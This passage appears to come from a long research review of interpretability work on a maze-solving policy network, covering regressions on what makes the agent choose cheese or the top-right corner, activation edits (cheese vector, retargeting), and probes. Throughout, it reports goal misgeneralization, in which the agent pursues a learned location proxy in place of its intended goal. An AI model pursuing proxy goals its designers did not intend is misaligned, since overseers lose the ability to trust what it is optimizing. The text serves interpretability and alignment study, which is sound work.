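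The team defended all three measures on the grounds that their coefficients rarely or never changed sign. They fitted a regression on 2,000 random splits of the data, using all six measures that had beaten the baseline, and only *K*, *P* and *S* kept the same sign every time. (The paper prints a positive coefficient for *S* in this regression, which must be a misprint, since the text lists *S* among the measures that kept their sign.) They also tried 200 random subsets of the measures. They first reported that *K* changed sign in a few of these, but the paper reports no changes for any of the three. A few changes would not be surprising, because the distance to the corner square and the distance to the 5×5 region are nearly the same quantity, with variance inflation factors of about 108. A regression that includes both can shift weight from one to the other with little effect on the fit.

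But stable signs are weaker evidence than they may seem, because any two of the random splits share most of their mazes. A pattern that occurs by chance in this sample will tend to show up in every split. Only new mazes can reveal such a pattern, and *S* stopped contributing in the second batch of mazes.

### Mazes edited by hand

The team also tested how the network responded to changes in a maze. When they moved walls to lengthen the path from the decision square to the cheese without changing the straight-line distances, the network became far less likely to move toward the cheese. In these tests, they measured the probability that the first move from the decision square was toward the cheese, not whether the mouse eventually reached it.

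This is why they were confident about *P* despite its small contribution to accuracy. An edit changes one distance and keeps the others fixed, which rarely happens in a random sample of mazes. They report similar but informal experience with *K*, where moving the cheese closer to the corner makes the mouse more likely to take it.

Their edits for *S* were few and gave mixed results. Mazes that isolate *S* are hard to build. Moving the cheese toward the decision square generally also changes its distance from the corner. To keep that distance fixed, the cheese has to move along an arc around the corner, and the walls have to change to keep the path the same length. A grid may have few squares that meet all these conditions.

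The edits best support the effect of walking distance to the cheese, but this effect does the least to distinguish the fixed-value model from shard theory. Both predict that the mouse will be less likely to go to the cheese when the walk is longer. *S* would distinguish them, but the evidence for it is weak, so most of the case against the fixed-value model depends on *K*.

### The fourth factor

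In their first analysis, from March 2023, Mini and colleagues kept four measures instead of three. With these they predicted 83.3 percent of outcomes in mazes not used for fitting, against a baseline of 69.1 percent. The fourth measure was the straight-line distance from the decision square to the top-right region. Its coefficient was +1.326, so the mouse was more likely to get the cheese when the decision square was farther from the top right.

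The team had expected the opposite, because a decision square far from the top right is less like those in training. The measure's coefficient was indeed negative when they used it alone, but it became positive when they combined it with the other measures, and dropping it made the predictions noticeably worse. They wrote that this confused them.

One reader warned that when measures are correlated, even the sign of a coefficient can mislead. The team then did the more careful analysis described above and concluded that the fourth factor was a statistical artifact.

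Another reader thought the sign was to be expected. If a longer walk to the cheese makes the mouse less likely to go for it, a longer walk to the top right corner should make the mouse less likely to go for the corner, and so more likely to choose the cheese. The fixed-value model treats the distance to the corner in the same way, although the reader explained it only in terms of effort.

The reader's point is a good one, and the team's test for artifacts doesn't answer it, because a real influence can easily fail that test. The team distrusted any measure whose sign changed when it was combined with others. When the decision square is far from the corner, the cheese tends to be too, and the cheese's distance from the corner makes the mouse less likely to take it. The square's distance from the corner therefore gets a negative sign when used alone. Once the regression holds the cheese's distance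 from the corner constant, a positive effect can appear.

The same reasoning applies to the path distance from the cheese to the corner, another measure the team set aside because its sign had flipped. Its coefficient alongside *K*, *P* and *S* was +1.099. This distance is the sum of the paths from the decision square to the two targets. The regression already includes the path to the cheese, so the coefficient gives the effect of a longer path to the corner. A mouse that avoids long walks would produce this sign, though the team saw no intuitive mechanism behind measures like this one. Adding the measure also raised accuracy by 1.7 points, from 82.4 to 84.1 percent, more than twice what *S* contributes.

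The corner's distance from the decision square therefore probably affects the choice. The reason is less clear, because at least two other explanations would give the same sign. One comes from shard theory. If the location proxy developed in mazes where the mouse made its choices near the top right, it may be weaker when the mouse is far from there, which would make the mouse more likely to choose the cheese.

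The other explanation is geometric. If the cheese's distances from the corner and the decision square are fixed, the decision square is farthest from the corner when the cheese lies between them. Moving toward the cheese then also means moving toward the top right, so a general pull in that direction would help the mouse reach the cheese.

In another regression, the team included both the path length from the cheese to the corner and the straight-line distance from the decision square to the top-right region. The coefficient for path length fell to 0.038, while the coefficient for straight-line distance was 1.239. An agent that counted steps should have shown the reverse. This slightly favors the explanations that don't depend on effort, but a penalized regression often gives nearly all the weight to one of two correlated measures. An edited maze would be a better test. Lengthening only the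 path from the decision square to the corner should make a mouse that avoids effort take the cheese more often, but should not affect a mouse drawn in a general direction.

### What arrivals leave out

All of these regressions predict whether the mouse reached the cheese, which can differ from whether it chose the cheese. Because each move is random, a longer path gives the mouse more chances to wander off. If it had a 1 percent chance of going astray for good at each step, it would complete a 10-step path 90 percent of the time and a 40-step path only 67 percent of the time, even if it was equally drawn to the cheese in both cases. The regression would count the difference as an effect of path distance on the mouse's decision. This problem was one reason the team looked at the first move in the edited mazes. They suspected that *S* would also show up more clearly in a regression on the network's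 outputs around the decision square.

The mouse can also fail to reach the cheese without going to the corner. In mazes like seed 0 it settles somewhere else, and the regression groups those runs with runs that end in the corner. A measure could therefore predict failure because it predicts that the mouse will get stuck, even if no two goals are competing.

Even a perfect record of the mouse's choices could not separate the pull of the cheese from the pull of the corner, because a regression measures only the difference between their weights. Cheese far from the corner might attract the mouse less, which fits Mini and colleagues' description of a cheese shard that is more strongly activated near the corner. But the regression would give the same results if the pull of the cheese stayed constant and the pull of the corner were stronger in those mazes. Distinguishing the two explanations requires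 changing one pull inside the network while leaving the other alone.

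## Editing the network's representation of cheese and corner

Mini and colleagues tried to change one pull at a time by editing some of the network's activations as it ran. Activations are the numbers the network computes on the way from the image to the action probabilities. The network then completed its computation from the edited numbers, with its trained parameters unchanged.

They made all these edits at one point about halfway through the network, where it has 128 channels. Each channel is a 16×16 grid of activations produced by one learned filter, for a total of 32,768 activations. The grids keep the layout of the image, so an activation at the upper left depends mainly on the upper left of the maze. Since the maze is 25 squares wide, each activation corresponds to an area about one and a half squares across.

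### Channels that follow the cheese

Peli Grietzer, a member of the team, noticed that channel 55 had positive values where the cheese was and negative values elsewhere. When the team moved the cheese, the positive values moved with it. Grietzer then set the whole channel to zero in dozens of mazes. This made the mouse slightly but reliably less drawn to cheese, with no other visible effect. Grietzer and Turner looked through the remaining channels by eye and found ten more that followed the cheese.

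A channel can track the cheese's position without affecting where the mouse goes. *Searching for Goals* reports a similar result for a different agent. Simple classifiers could accurately predict that agent's likely subgoals from its activations, but adding the patterns they had learned back into the network did not make the agent pursue other goals.

Mini and colleagues used resampling to test whether the eleven channels matter. They ran the network on a second maze, recorded the values of the eleven channels, and substituted these values while the network processed the first maze, leaving the other 117 channels unchanged. If the eleven channels carry only the location of the cheese, values from a maze with cheese in the same place should make no difference, even if its walls are completely different. Values from a maze with cheese elsewhere should make the mouse act as if the cheese were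 in that location.

In 200 mazes, substituting values from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the most likely action at the decision square 40 percent of the time. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the figure was 11 percent. The first figure can fall short of 100 percent without contradicting the hypothesis, because the old and new locations may lie down the same branch, and a mouse that was already ignoring the cheese may ignore it in the new place too. The 11 percent is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis, and the team concluded that the channels also affect behavior weakly through something other than the cheese's location.

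A second measurement gave a less clear result. The team computed the action probabilities at every open square of 30 mazes and averaged how much resampling changed them. As a control, they repeated this with eleven channels picked at random from the rest.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

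The location of the cheese matters for the cheese-tracking channels and not for the others, as the hypothesis predicts. But most of the 1.26 percent remains when the cheese is in the same place, and Turner considered these results somewhat weaker than they should be if the hypothesis were right. This may be partly because the team picked channels that have large effects in general, so that any replacement disturbs the network more. Also, most squares in a maze are in corridors, where the mouse would go the same way whatever it was seeking, so an average over all squares hides large changes at a few forks.

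The mouse went to the substituted cheese location when the values came from a maze with cheese near the top right, but when they came from a maze with cheese at the bottom right, it usually still went to the top right. Maze size, which complicates the regressions, cannot explain this difference because the maze is the same in both cases. However, the test does not show that cheese at the bottom right attracts the mouse less. The pull of the top-right corner would bring the mouse most of the way to any cheese there, but would work against a trip to the bottom right.

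### Moving the target with one activation

Turner guessed that moving the positive values in channel 55 would move the mouse. The team picked a square, set the one matching activation in channel 55 to +5.5, and left the other 32,767 activations alone. The mouse often went to the chosen square and ignored the real cheese, which the team calls retargeting.

The +5.5 edit is far stronger than anything the network normally produces in this channel, where real cheese gives a value of about 0.6. The team chose this strength by trying a range on seed 0. They also tried replacing the whole channel with an artificial one that had a single high value at the target and −0.2, a typical background value, everywhere else. This worked about as well, and the mouse was slightly less attracted to the real cheese, presumably because the artificial channel no longer marked it. So the positive values seem to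 cause most of the effect, and the pattern of negative values around them may be close to noise.

To measure retargeting, Mini and colleagues calculated how readily the mouse would walk straight to each square *s*_t from its starting square *s*_0:

P_path(*s*_t | π) = [π(*a*_0 | *s*_0) × π(*a*_1 | *s*_1) × … × π(*a*_(t−1) | *s*_(t−1))]^(1/*t*)

Here *a*_0, *a*_1 and so on are the moves along the only shortest path, and *t* is the number of moves. The product in brackets is the probability that the mouse follows this path without a detour or pause. Taking the *t*-th root gives the geometric mean of the move probabilities, so that long paths do not score lower just for being long. A mouse that chose among its five actions with equal probability would score 0.2 for every square.

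The team removed the cheese from the mazes and targeted each square in turn. In 13×13 mazes, the average over all open squares was 0.647 when they edited only channel 55. It rose to 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels, with a much smaller value of +1.0 in each. Putting actual cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. The team inferred that the network also tracks cheese in ways they had not found. Later researchers used probes to look for cheese information and also searched the last convolutional layer.

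A high average doesn't guarantee that the edit changed which way the mouse goes where the paths fork. Suppose the path to a target has 20 moves, and the mouse makes the right move with probability 0.9 at 19 squares but only 0.1 at the fork. The path still scores 0.81, although the mouse would take the wrong branch nine times out of ten.

Retargeting works worst for squares far from the path between the start and the top-right corner. In the team's plot, the score falls from about 0.9 for squares on that path to below 0.3 for squares 25 steps away from it. The edited network still scored higher than the unedited one at every distance. In some mazes, the edit did not change the mouse's most likely route, which still led to the top right.

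The score would fall as targets get farther from the top-right path even if their pull were constant, so the fall doesn't by itself show that the pull weakens with distance. Suppose the mouse makes the right move with a probability of 0.95 on each of the ten steps it shares with the corner path and 0.6 on every step after the fork. A target 5 steps past the fork then scores 0.82, while one 20 steps past it scores 0.70, because more of its route lies after the fork.

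A team member estimated off the cuff that retargeting in the largest mazes would succeed about 50 percent of the time for the top left and 14 percent for the bottom right. The team first had the impression that the agent was easier to steer in large mazes, but their later measurements show the average score falling as mazes get larger. Both could be true, since large mazes have more squares far from the top-right path, and these lower the average.

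The edited mouse usually still finds its way through the maze competently, but to a different place. Even this partial success was not guaranteed. Mini and colleagues point out that the network might have used the cheese to work out where the top right was, in which case channels with conflicting information about the cheese's location could have left the mouse unable to get through the maze. So the location of the network's target is at least partly separate from its ability to find a route. *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* extends this approach to an agent that has to collect several keys.

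### The cheese vector

Before finding channel 55, the team had already made the mouse ignore cheese by a cruder method. They ran the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, with the mouse at its starting square both times. Subtracting the second set of activations from the first gives what they call the cheese vector:

cheese vector = activations with cheese − activations without cheese

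The edit then adds a multiple α of this vector to the network's activations at every later step, so α = −1 subtracts it.

The team explains the method with an imaginary network with only two activations. If these are (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without, the cheese vector is (1, 1). Suppose the mouse is now somewhere else in the maze, where the activations would normally be (0, 0). Subtracting the vector changes them to (−1, −1), and the network computes its next move from those numbers. The real cheese vector works the same way but has 32,768 entries.

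The edit must succeed at the starting square, because the activations there are (1, 3) and subtracting (1, 1) leaves (0, 2), which is what the network would compute without cheese. At any other square, the mouse's position has changed the image, so the same vector is not guaranteed to cancel the effect of the cheese.

Across 100 mazes, subtracting the vector lowered the median probability of moving toward the cheese at the decision square from 0.81 to 0.03. The probability of moving toward the top right rose substantially, while other actions, such as staying put or turning back, changed little. To check that they were not simply disrupting the network, the team added random numbers of similar size instead, which made the mouse's moves incoherent.

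Adding the cheese vector had almost no effect on the 5×5 network. The team had first thought the vector represented a general motivation to seek cheese, in which case adding it should have made the mouse seek cheese more strongly. Grietzer suggested that it instead affected the network's ability to detect cheese at one particular location. Subtracting the vector would then signal that no cheese is there, while adding it would signal that cheese is definitely there, which makes no difference if the network has already detected it.

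Under Grietzer's hypothesis, a cheese vector from one maze should work in another only if the cheese is in the same place. The vector from seed 0 worked in seed 795, which has different walls but the same cheese position, and had no effect in seed 3. In general, vectors worked in other mazes when the cheese was within about two squares of its original position.

The hypothesis also predicts that subtracting the vector has the same effect as removing the cheese from the maze. It did in seeds 0 and 12, but in seed 7 and a few other mazes, the mouse behaved differently in the two cases. Erasing the cheese is therefore a good but incomplete description of what the vector does.

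One commenter expected the method to work almost anywhere in the network. Subtracting the cheese from the pixels of the image would obviously remove it, and the commenter expected the same at later layers for as long as the network was still decoding the image. On this view, the method would stop working at the layer where planning started. Turner reports that the team tried the subtraction at every available layer and picked the only one that "seemed interesting." This is some evidence against the commenter's prediction, but the team might not have found a layer interesting if the edit there simply removed the cheese.

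The effect also appears in networks other than the 5×5 one. Turner deliberately did not look at the 14 other networks in the set before giving an 80 percent probability that the method would clearly work in at least seven of them. It worked in all of those whose mouse goes out of its way for cheese, although the evidence for the 2×2 network is limited because its mouse seldom does. In the 6×6 network, adding the vector made the mouse seek cheese more, at least in seed 0. Adding the vector can therefore work in a nearly identical network, which any explanation of its failure in the 5×5 network has to allow for.

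### The top-right vector

Finding a second vector took longer because Turner's first attempts, in January 2023, failed. The attempt that worked relied on Grietzer's observation that the mouse is more strongly attracted to the top right in mazes with an open path to the extreme top right of the image. Turner took a maze without such a path, made a copy in which the highest reachable square at the right was farther up, and ran the network on both with the mouse at the start. The top-right vector is the activations for the copy minus those for the original.

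Adding this vector draws the mouse to the top-right corner, even in seed 0, where the unedited mouse never gets there. Adding half the vector had only a minor effect in that maze, and adding five times the vector did little more than adding it once. At 20 times the vector, the mouse tended to move down or left at every square. The vector usually had less effect in small mazes, and it had none in seed 1, a 3×3 maze.

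Like the cheese vector, the top-right vector works in only one direction. Subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to go to the top right, and Turner could not explain why.

The vector from seed 0 also worked in other mazes. It took the mouse to the corner in seed 2, and in seed 28 it seemed to make the mouse go up and then right, though not quite to the corner. A vector from seed 1 drew the mouse to the middle of the much larger maze in seed 60. The generator surrounds small mazes with wall, so the top right of a 3×3 maze lies near the center of the image. The vector therefore probably represents a location in the image, much as the cheese vector does, rather than a goal of reaching the top right of any maze.

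The team also subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector at the same step. The mouse ignored the cheese and was more strongly attracted to the corner. Mini and colleagues were surprised that the two edits did not interfere, since training had never required the network to cope with such additions. They say only that the two vectors sometimes combine in this way.

### What separate edits prove

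The mouse's pulls toward cheese and corner can be adjusted separately, which may suggest that it has separate motivations but doesn't prove it. Neuropsychologists have long made a similar inference about the brain. If one injury impairs reading but spares speech, and another impairs speech but spares reading, they call the pattern a double dissociation and often take it as evidence that the two abilities depend on separate mechanisms.

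The maze edits show only half of that pattern. Subtracting the cheese vector weakens the pull of cheese and leaves the mouse able to go to the corner, but subtracting the top-right vector does not do the reverse, which would be to weaken the pull of the corner and leave the mouse able to go to the cheese. The two vector edits that work also both shift the balance toward the corner, and at a decision square, a weaker pull toward cheese looks like a stronger pull toward the corner. The best evidence that the top-right vector has a separate effect is seed 0, where it moves the mouse's final destination from one part of the right side to another.

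A complete double dissociation would not have settled the question either. *Commentary on Thomas* describes a network that David Plaut trained in 1995 to map the spellings of words to their meanings. Concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract ones, so they made better use of the recurrent connections, which feed activity back into the network, and depended less on the feed-forward connections. Damage to the recurrent connections hurt concrete words more, and damage to the feed-forward connections hurt abstract words more, yet the network had no separate module for either kind of word. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* reports apparent double dissociations even in a network with a single route and a single mechanism. It attributes them to ordinary variation, where the striking cases come from the two ends of a bell curve.

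Some alternative explanations for dissociations in brains don't apply to the mouse. *Systemic neuropsychology* notes that a dissociation may reflect how a brain reorganizes itself after damage, but the maze network's parameters are fixed and it has no memory. Chance is also unlikely to explain a fall from 0.81 to 0.03 across 100 mazes. A more basic problem remains, which is that an agent with one objective also needs separate information about each of its options. If a booking site stops listing one of two hotels, a traveler will choose the other, but this doesn't show that the traveler has a separate motivation for each hotel.

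### Belief or motivation

A commenter raised much the same objection when Mini and colleagues first published their results. The team had described channel 55 as part of the mouse's cheese-seeking motivation. The commenter asked why it wasn't simply the mouse's belief about where the cheese is, since one would expect that belief to change when someone moves the cheese.

Grietzer replied that the channels are not interchangeable, because although several encode the location of the cheese, each seems to start a computation that encourages the mouse to pursue cheese under slightly different conditions. The evidence is that raising an activation in channel 88 has much the same effect as raising one in channel 55, while the effect of channel 42 seems limited to certain parts of the maze. Ulisse Mini also traced how much each activation contributes to the output and found that later layers use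 channels 55 and 42 differently.

Turner replied by defining the mouse's cheese-seeking motivation as whatever part of the network's computation attracts it to a particular place, which is the cheese's location whenever there is cheese. Under this definition, changing where the network locates the cheese changes part of that computation, and so changes the motivation. Turner added that any motivation must ultimately consist of operations that don't look motivational on their own. In the later work on the top-right vector, Turner similarly defined wanting X as something that "contextually influences the policy to steer towards X."

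The commenter accepted that motivation must reduce to simpler operations but argued that it matters which part one edits. A sufficiently capable agent makes complicated plans, so the effects of changing its beliefs are hard to predict. Changing its values might give more reliable control, if an identifiable part of the agent contains them. Turner agreed that retargeting was not a practical way to control very capable systems and was more interested in using it to learn how training forms motivations.

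Turner's definition doesn't help decide between one objective and several. An agent that compared every destination by a single standard would also have some computation that draws it to cheese, and on this definition that computation would be a cheese-seeking motivation. Grietzer's claim is more useful because it could turn out to be false. If each channel feeds a computation with its own conditions, the network has the kind of structure that shard theory describes. But the evidence for this was preliminary, and the team acknowledged they did not yet understand how the rest of the network used any of the channels.

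A clearer test would change how the network uses its information about the cheese without changing the information itself. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) comes closer to this in an agent that pushes boxes. The researchers identified the network's representation of the moves the agent was going to make. At squares along a short route, they added the representation for never moving there, and at another square they added the one for moving in a particular direction. These edits target the agent's plan, whereas moving the high value in channel 55 changes where the network registers cheese and lets it respond as usual.

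### One objective with an edited view of the maze

Suppose the mouse has a single objective that values both the cheese and the top right, and the edits change only what it registers in the maze. Retargeting and resampling would then work because the mouse goes where it registers cheese. This account would also explain why each vector works in only one direction, if Grietzer's idea about cheese extends to the top-right vector. Turner made that vector by comparing a maze with an extra path to one without it, so the vector may mark a path as present.

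| Edit | What happens | What the edit would do to the perceived maze |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the cheese vector | The mouse mostly ignores the cheese | Remove cheese that is there |
| Add the cheese vector | Almost nothing | Mark cheese that the network already registers |
| Add the top-right vector | The mouse goes to the extreme top right | Add a path that is not there |
| Subtract the top-right vector | Almost nothing | Remove a path that was never there |

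A reader of Turner's work on the top-right vector proposed an objective of this kind. The value of an outcome is *x* + *y*, plus 10 if the mouse has found the cheese, where *x* and *y* are the mouse's horizontal and vertical position. If the edit makes the network register a path to the extreme top right, the highest available value of *x* + *y* goes up, and the corner becomes more attractive relative to the cheese.

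That formula cannot be quite right, because it fails in seed 0 even without edits. The top right of that maze is reachable, and a mouse maximizing *x* + *y* would go there, but the actual mouse stops well short of it. The network could still have a single objective if it misjudges the maze or values some other quantity that the formula leaves out, but the edits give no independent evidence of either.

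Raising channel 42 works only in certain parts of the maze, which is also hard to explain on this account. If all eleven channels fed one estimate of the cheese's position, and one objective used that estimate, raising any of them at a given square should have a broadly similar effect. Some might have more influence than others, but there would be no obvious reason for one to be limited to certain areas. A defender could reply that channel 42 is a detector specialized for those areas, which would make it a limited source of information and not a separate motivation. Explaining the same-location resampling result requires a further addition to the account, since the eleven channels evidently carry more than the cheese's position.

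Seed 7 and the 6×6 network are less serious problems. The cheese vector comes from a single mouse position, so it may remove the cheese imperfectly when the mouse is elsewhere. The 6×6 network may detect cheese less confidently, which would let the added vector have an effect.

The gap between the top left and the bottom right is hard for both descriptions to explain. Reflecting a maze across the diagonal from the start to the top-right corner swaps the top left and the bottom right but leaves the start and the top-right corner in place. The two regions are therefore equally far from that corner in a straight line and, on average over many random mazes, by path. The region that held the cheese in training is symmetrical across the same diagonal. If the team member's rough estimates of 50 and 14 percent are close to right, something other than distance makes the mouse easier to steer upward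 than to the right.

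## How the competing pulls become an action

The edits in the previous section act about halfway through the network, where eleven channels mark the location of the cheese. The network must then turn that information into a preference for one move over the others. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, a July 2023 project from the AI safety training program ARENA, examines the last convolutional layer, just before the layers that compute the action probabilities.

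### Channels for directions

The author made two mazes that differ only in the position of one wall. In the first the mouse has to go up to get the cheese, and in the second it has to go right. Any part of the network that distinguishes the mazes must have different activations in them, so the author looked for large differences and found the largest in channel 121. Rotating the two mazes gave eight in all. The channel's activations added up to 36.7 and 35.3 in the two mazes where the way to the cheese led up, and to between 1.4 and 10.4 in the other six. Adding them up discards their positions, but this loses little because the channel has high values only around the mouse.

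Other channels in the layer seem to work the same way. Among the ten with the largest differences, channels 121 and 71 were labeled "up," 73 "right," 112 "left," and 123 and 17 "down." A few appear to cover two directions, such as channel 21, which is high when the path leads down or left. The labels come from the same eight mazes, and only channels 121 and 73 were checked in random ones.

That check used 25×25 mazes with the mouse placed on the decision square, and included only those where the channel's total was above 30. The figures for channel 121 come from 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the top-right 5×5 squares and 1,000 with the cheese elsewhere.

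| Where the channel's direction leads, and what the mouse does | Channel 121 (up), cheese in top-right 5×5 | Channel 121 (up), cheese elsewhere | Channel 73 (right), cheese in top-right 5×5 | Channel 73 (right), cheese elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the cheese, and the mouse goes that way | 99.5% | 34.7% | 98% | 33% |
| To the cheese, but the mouse goes another way | 0% | 4.4% | 0% | 0% |
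| To the corner, and the mouse goes that way | 0.2% | 60.4% | 0% | 65% |
| To the corner, but the mouse goes another way | 0.3% | 0.5% | 2% | 2% |

When the cheese is where it was in training, a high value in channel 121 means that the cheese is almost certainly up. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse still goes up in 95 percent of the mazes, but in most of them this takes it toward the corner. The author thinks the final layers use a high value as a sign that the path to the cheese leads up. This sign was reliable in training, and the final layers still respond to it the same way when it isn't. The author also says the contrast between the two groups of mazes is probably exaggerated, because the decision square tends to be closer to both targets when the cheese is near the corner.

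The numbers also fit a simpler interpretation, that the channel always represented the direction the mouse was about to move rather than the direction of the cheese. In training, the mouse nearly always moved toward the cheese, so the two interpretations can be distinguished only off distribution. There, a high value matches the mouse's move 95 percent of the time and the direction of the cheese only 39 percent of the time.

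The figures also do not show that channel 121 favors the corner over the cheese. The corner is never below the mouse, while the cheese can be anywhere, so a branch that leads up is probably more likely to lead to the corner than to the cheese. A separate plot gives better evidence of a bias: the channel becomes less likely to indicate the path to the cheese as the cheese gets farther from the corner. This fits the distance effect in the regressions.

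Setting the channel to zero tests whether it causes the mouse to go up. The test used 15×15 mazes with the cheese exactly in the bottom-right corner, since in 25×25 mazes the mouse hardly ever gets that cheese. The mouse starts at the bottom left and seldom needs to go up, so removing an upward push should help it. The unedited mouse reached the cheese in 40 percent of 1,000 mazes and the edited mouse in 52 percent. With the edit, the outcome changed from failure to success in 15.7 percent of the mazes and from success to failure in 3.5 percent. Because moves are random, some outcomes would have changed on a second run anyway, but chance alone should produce about as many losses as gains.

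This is good evidence that channel 121 pushes the mouse up, but weak evidence about what the mouse is seeking, because a mouse less inclined to go up will end at the bottom right more often whether or not there is cheese there. Running the same mazes without cheese would have shown how much of the gain depended on the cheese. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general problem. An edit can show that a component matters without showing what it does, partly because the rest of the network may compensate for the change. The paper recommends stating in advance which operation the component performs, then predicting which quantities an edit should change and which it should leave unchanged.

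The author also set sixteen important channels to zero at once. The mouse's moves changed in many places, but it still went to the cheese, so information about direction is probably spread over many channels. The author considers zeroing a poor test, though. Some of the channels are normally never near zero (channel 7 ranges from about 20 to 55), so zero is not a neutral value for them.

### Adding up the pushes

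Based on these results, the author hypothesizes that the network has many separate components, each of which responds to different features of the image and, when active, pushes for a particular move. A component sometimes pushes along the path to the cheese and sometimes along the path to the corner. Under this hypothesis, the final layers combine the pushes, and the mouse takes whichever path gets the larger total push.

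The author doesn't say how the final layers combine the pushes. The simplest possibility is a weighted sum. If *c*_i is the total activation of channel *i*, and *w*_(a,i) is how strongly that channel favors action *a*, then

score(*a*) = Σ_i *w*_(a,i) *c*_i

*p*(*a*) = e^(score(*a*)) / Σ_b e^(score(*b*))

Suppose channel 121 adds 3 to the score for up, channel 73 adds 2 to the score for right, and nothing else affects the choice. The mouse then has a 73 percent probability of going up. If channel 121 is set to zero, that probability falls to 12 percent. The real network has two fully connected layers here, which can combine the channels in more complicated ways than adding them.

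A commenter wrote that the hypothesis was basically shard theory's picture of the network. The author agreed that shard theory fits well, but had not been thinking of it while writing. Like shard theory, the hypothesis involves many influences and no explicit comparison of outcomes. However, its components correspond to directions rather than targets. Channel 121 pushes the mouse up, toward cheese in one maze and toward the corner in another, so it is neither a cheese shard nor a location proxy.

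The equations also fit an agent with one objective. Earlier layers could compare the cheese and the corner by a single standard, choose one, and activate the channels for the direction that leads there. The final sum would then only carry out that choice. Under the author's hypothesis, however, the network has not yet chosen at the last convolutional layer, so channels favoring the cheese and channels favoring the corner should both be active there.

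Mazes in which the cheese is up and the corner is to the right could help distinguish these accounts. If channels 121 and 73 are both high at the decision square, the final layers still have to resolve the conflict. If only the channel for the mouse's eventual move is high, earlier layers have probably resolved it already. The published tables cannot settle this, because they cover one channel at a time and only where its value is high. The mouse follows such a channel at least 95 percent of the time, which suggests that strong pushes in opposing directions seldom occur together. Subtracting the cheese vector in these mazes would further test the accounts. If the pulls are still separate at this layer, channel 121 should fall and channel 73 should stay about the same. If the conflict is already resolved, channel 73 should rise as the mouse switches to the corner.

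### The mouse in an open grid

In 2024, a participant in a course at BlueDot Impact, which teaches AI safety, tested the network in 15×15 mazes with no interior walls. The participant expected the mouse to head for the top right by default and to respond to cheese only when it was nearby.

The first part of this expectation failed. In an open grid without cheese, a mouse that just wanted to be in the top-right corner should move up or right from every square. This mouse did so only near the edges and the other corners, and its moves in the middle showed no consistent direction.

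The network can steer in an open grid to some extent, although its training mazes all consisted of corridors. When the participant put cheese in the top-right corner, the mouse headed for it decisively, though the effect was uneven across the grid. A loss of competence therefore does not fully explain the missing pull in the middle. The pull toward the corner may depend on walls or corridors that lead there, which would fit Grietzer's observation that it is stronger in mazes with an open path to the extreme top right.

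The second part of the expectation was better supported. When the cheese was in one of the other three corners or near the center, the mouse's moves changed in the surrounding squares and stayed much the same elsewhere. The fixed-value model doesn't easily explain this. Nothing else seems to attract the mouse in the middle of the grid, so even heavily discounted cheese should attract it there from any distance. However, a planner that loses track of distant cheese in open space would behave the same way, and the participant judged the effect by eye from plots of the mouse's preferred moves.

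The participant then measured how much cheese changes the network's internal activations. For a layer with *n* activations, the measure is

‖*h*_with − *h*_without‖ / √*n*

where *h*_with and *h*_without are the layer's activations with and without cheese. The cheese stayed in the bottom-left corner while the mouse moved along the diagonal to the top right. In the early layers, the mouse's position made little difference. In the last third of the convolutional layers and beyond, cheese had a larger effect when the mouse was close, and the effect had mostly faded by about four diagonal squares. The fully connected layer after the convolutions showed the sharpest peak.

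One would expect this pattern if the network responds more strongly to nearby cheese. But every step away from the cheese in this test was also a step toward the top-right corner, so the fading could depend on either distance. Repeating the measurement along the other diagonal, or with the cheese in several places, would separate the effects of the two distances.

### Encoding and use

If distant cheese hardly affects the mouse's moves, one possible reason is that information about it gets lost on the way through the network. The participant tested this with probes. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property of the input from a network's activations. The network itself stays as it is. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives the form of a linear probe as

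*ŷ* = *g*(*Wh* + *b*)

where *h* contains the activations of one layer, *W* and *b* are the numbers that the probe learns, *g* turns the result into a prediction, and *ŷ* is that prediction. Here the prediction was whether the maze contained cheese. The examples covered every combination of mouse and cheese positions in the open grid, and half of them had no cheese.

The probes succeeded in every layer tested, with perfect accuracy in most, although the participant had expected them to fail in later layers when the mouse was far from the cheese. Early in the network, a probe needed more than 100 activations to succeed, but in the layer with the cheese-tracking channels, a single activation was enough for high accuracy. At the network's output, accuracy was still about 90 percent.

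A successful probe shows that a property can be worked out from a layer's activations, but it doesn't show that later layers use the property to choose an action. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) found a mismatch between what probes could read and what affected the answer in a network that counts objects in images. They trained probes to read the total count from the parts of the network that correspond to individual objects. They also replaced the activations of those parts with activations from an image with a different count, to see whether the network's answer changed. In the final layers, the probes were more than 90 percent accurate, but the replacements had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, the probes did poorly, yet replacing an object's activations could change the answer from 1 to 2.

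Testing whether a network uses a piece of information therefore requires changing that information and observing what the network does. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) did this with the language model BERT by removing a property, such as a word's part of speech, from its activations. How accurately a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much the model's predictions depended on it. Mini and colleagues ran such a test on the maze agent at one layer by editing the cheese-tracking channels. The probing project included no edits, so it shows only that information about distant cheese is available throughout the network.

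The result at the output is different, because the output determines the action probabilities. If distant cheese had no effect there, no probe could detect the cheese from the output. An accuracy of 90 percent therefore suggests that cheese slightly alters the output from most positions, including many where its effect on the mouse's preferred move is too small to see. The influence of cheese seems to fade with distance rather than stop at a boundary. Not every change in the output affects behavior, however, since the network has 15 outputs for five actions, and seven of those outputs mean staying put.

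The participant also trained probes to estimate the straight-line distance between the mouse and the cheese. These did poorly in early layers but explained 98 percent of the variation in the layer with the cheese-tracking channels, using 10,000 activations. Slightly later in the network, even a single activation carried much of the information. But in a grid without walls, path distance and straight-line distance rise and fall together, so a probe for one will also do well if the network encodes the other. The probe results therefore do little to settle the dispute over whether straight-line distance affects the mouse's choices.

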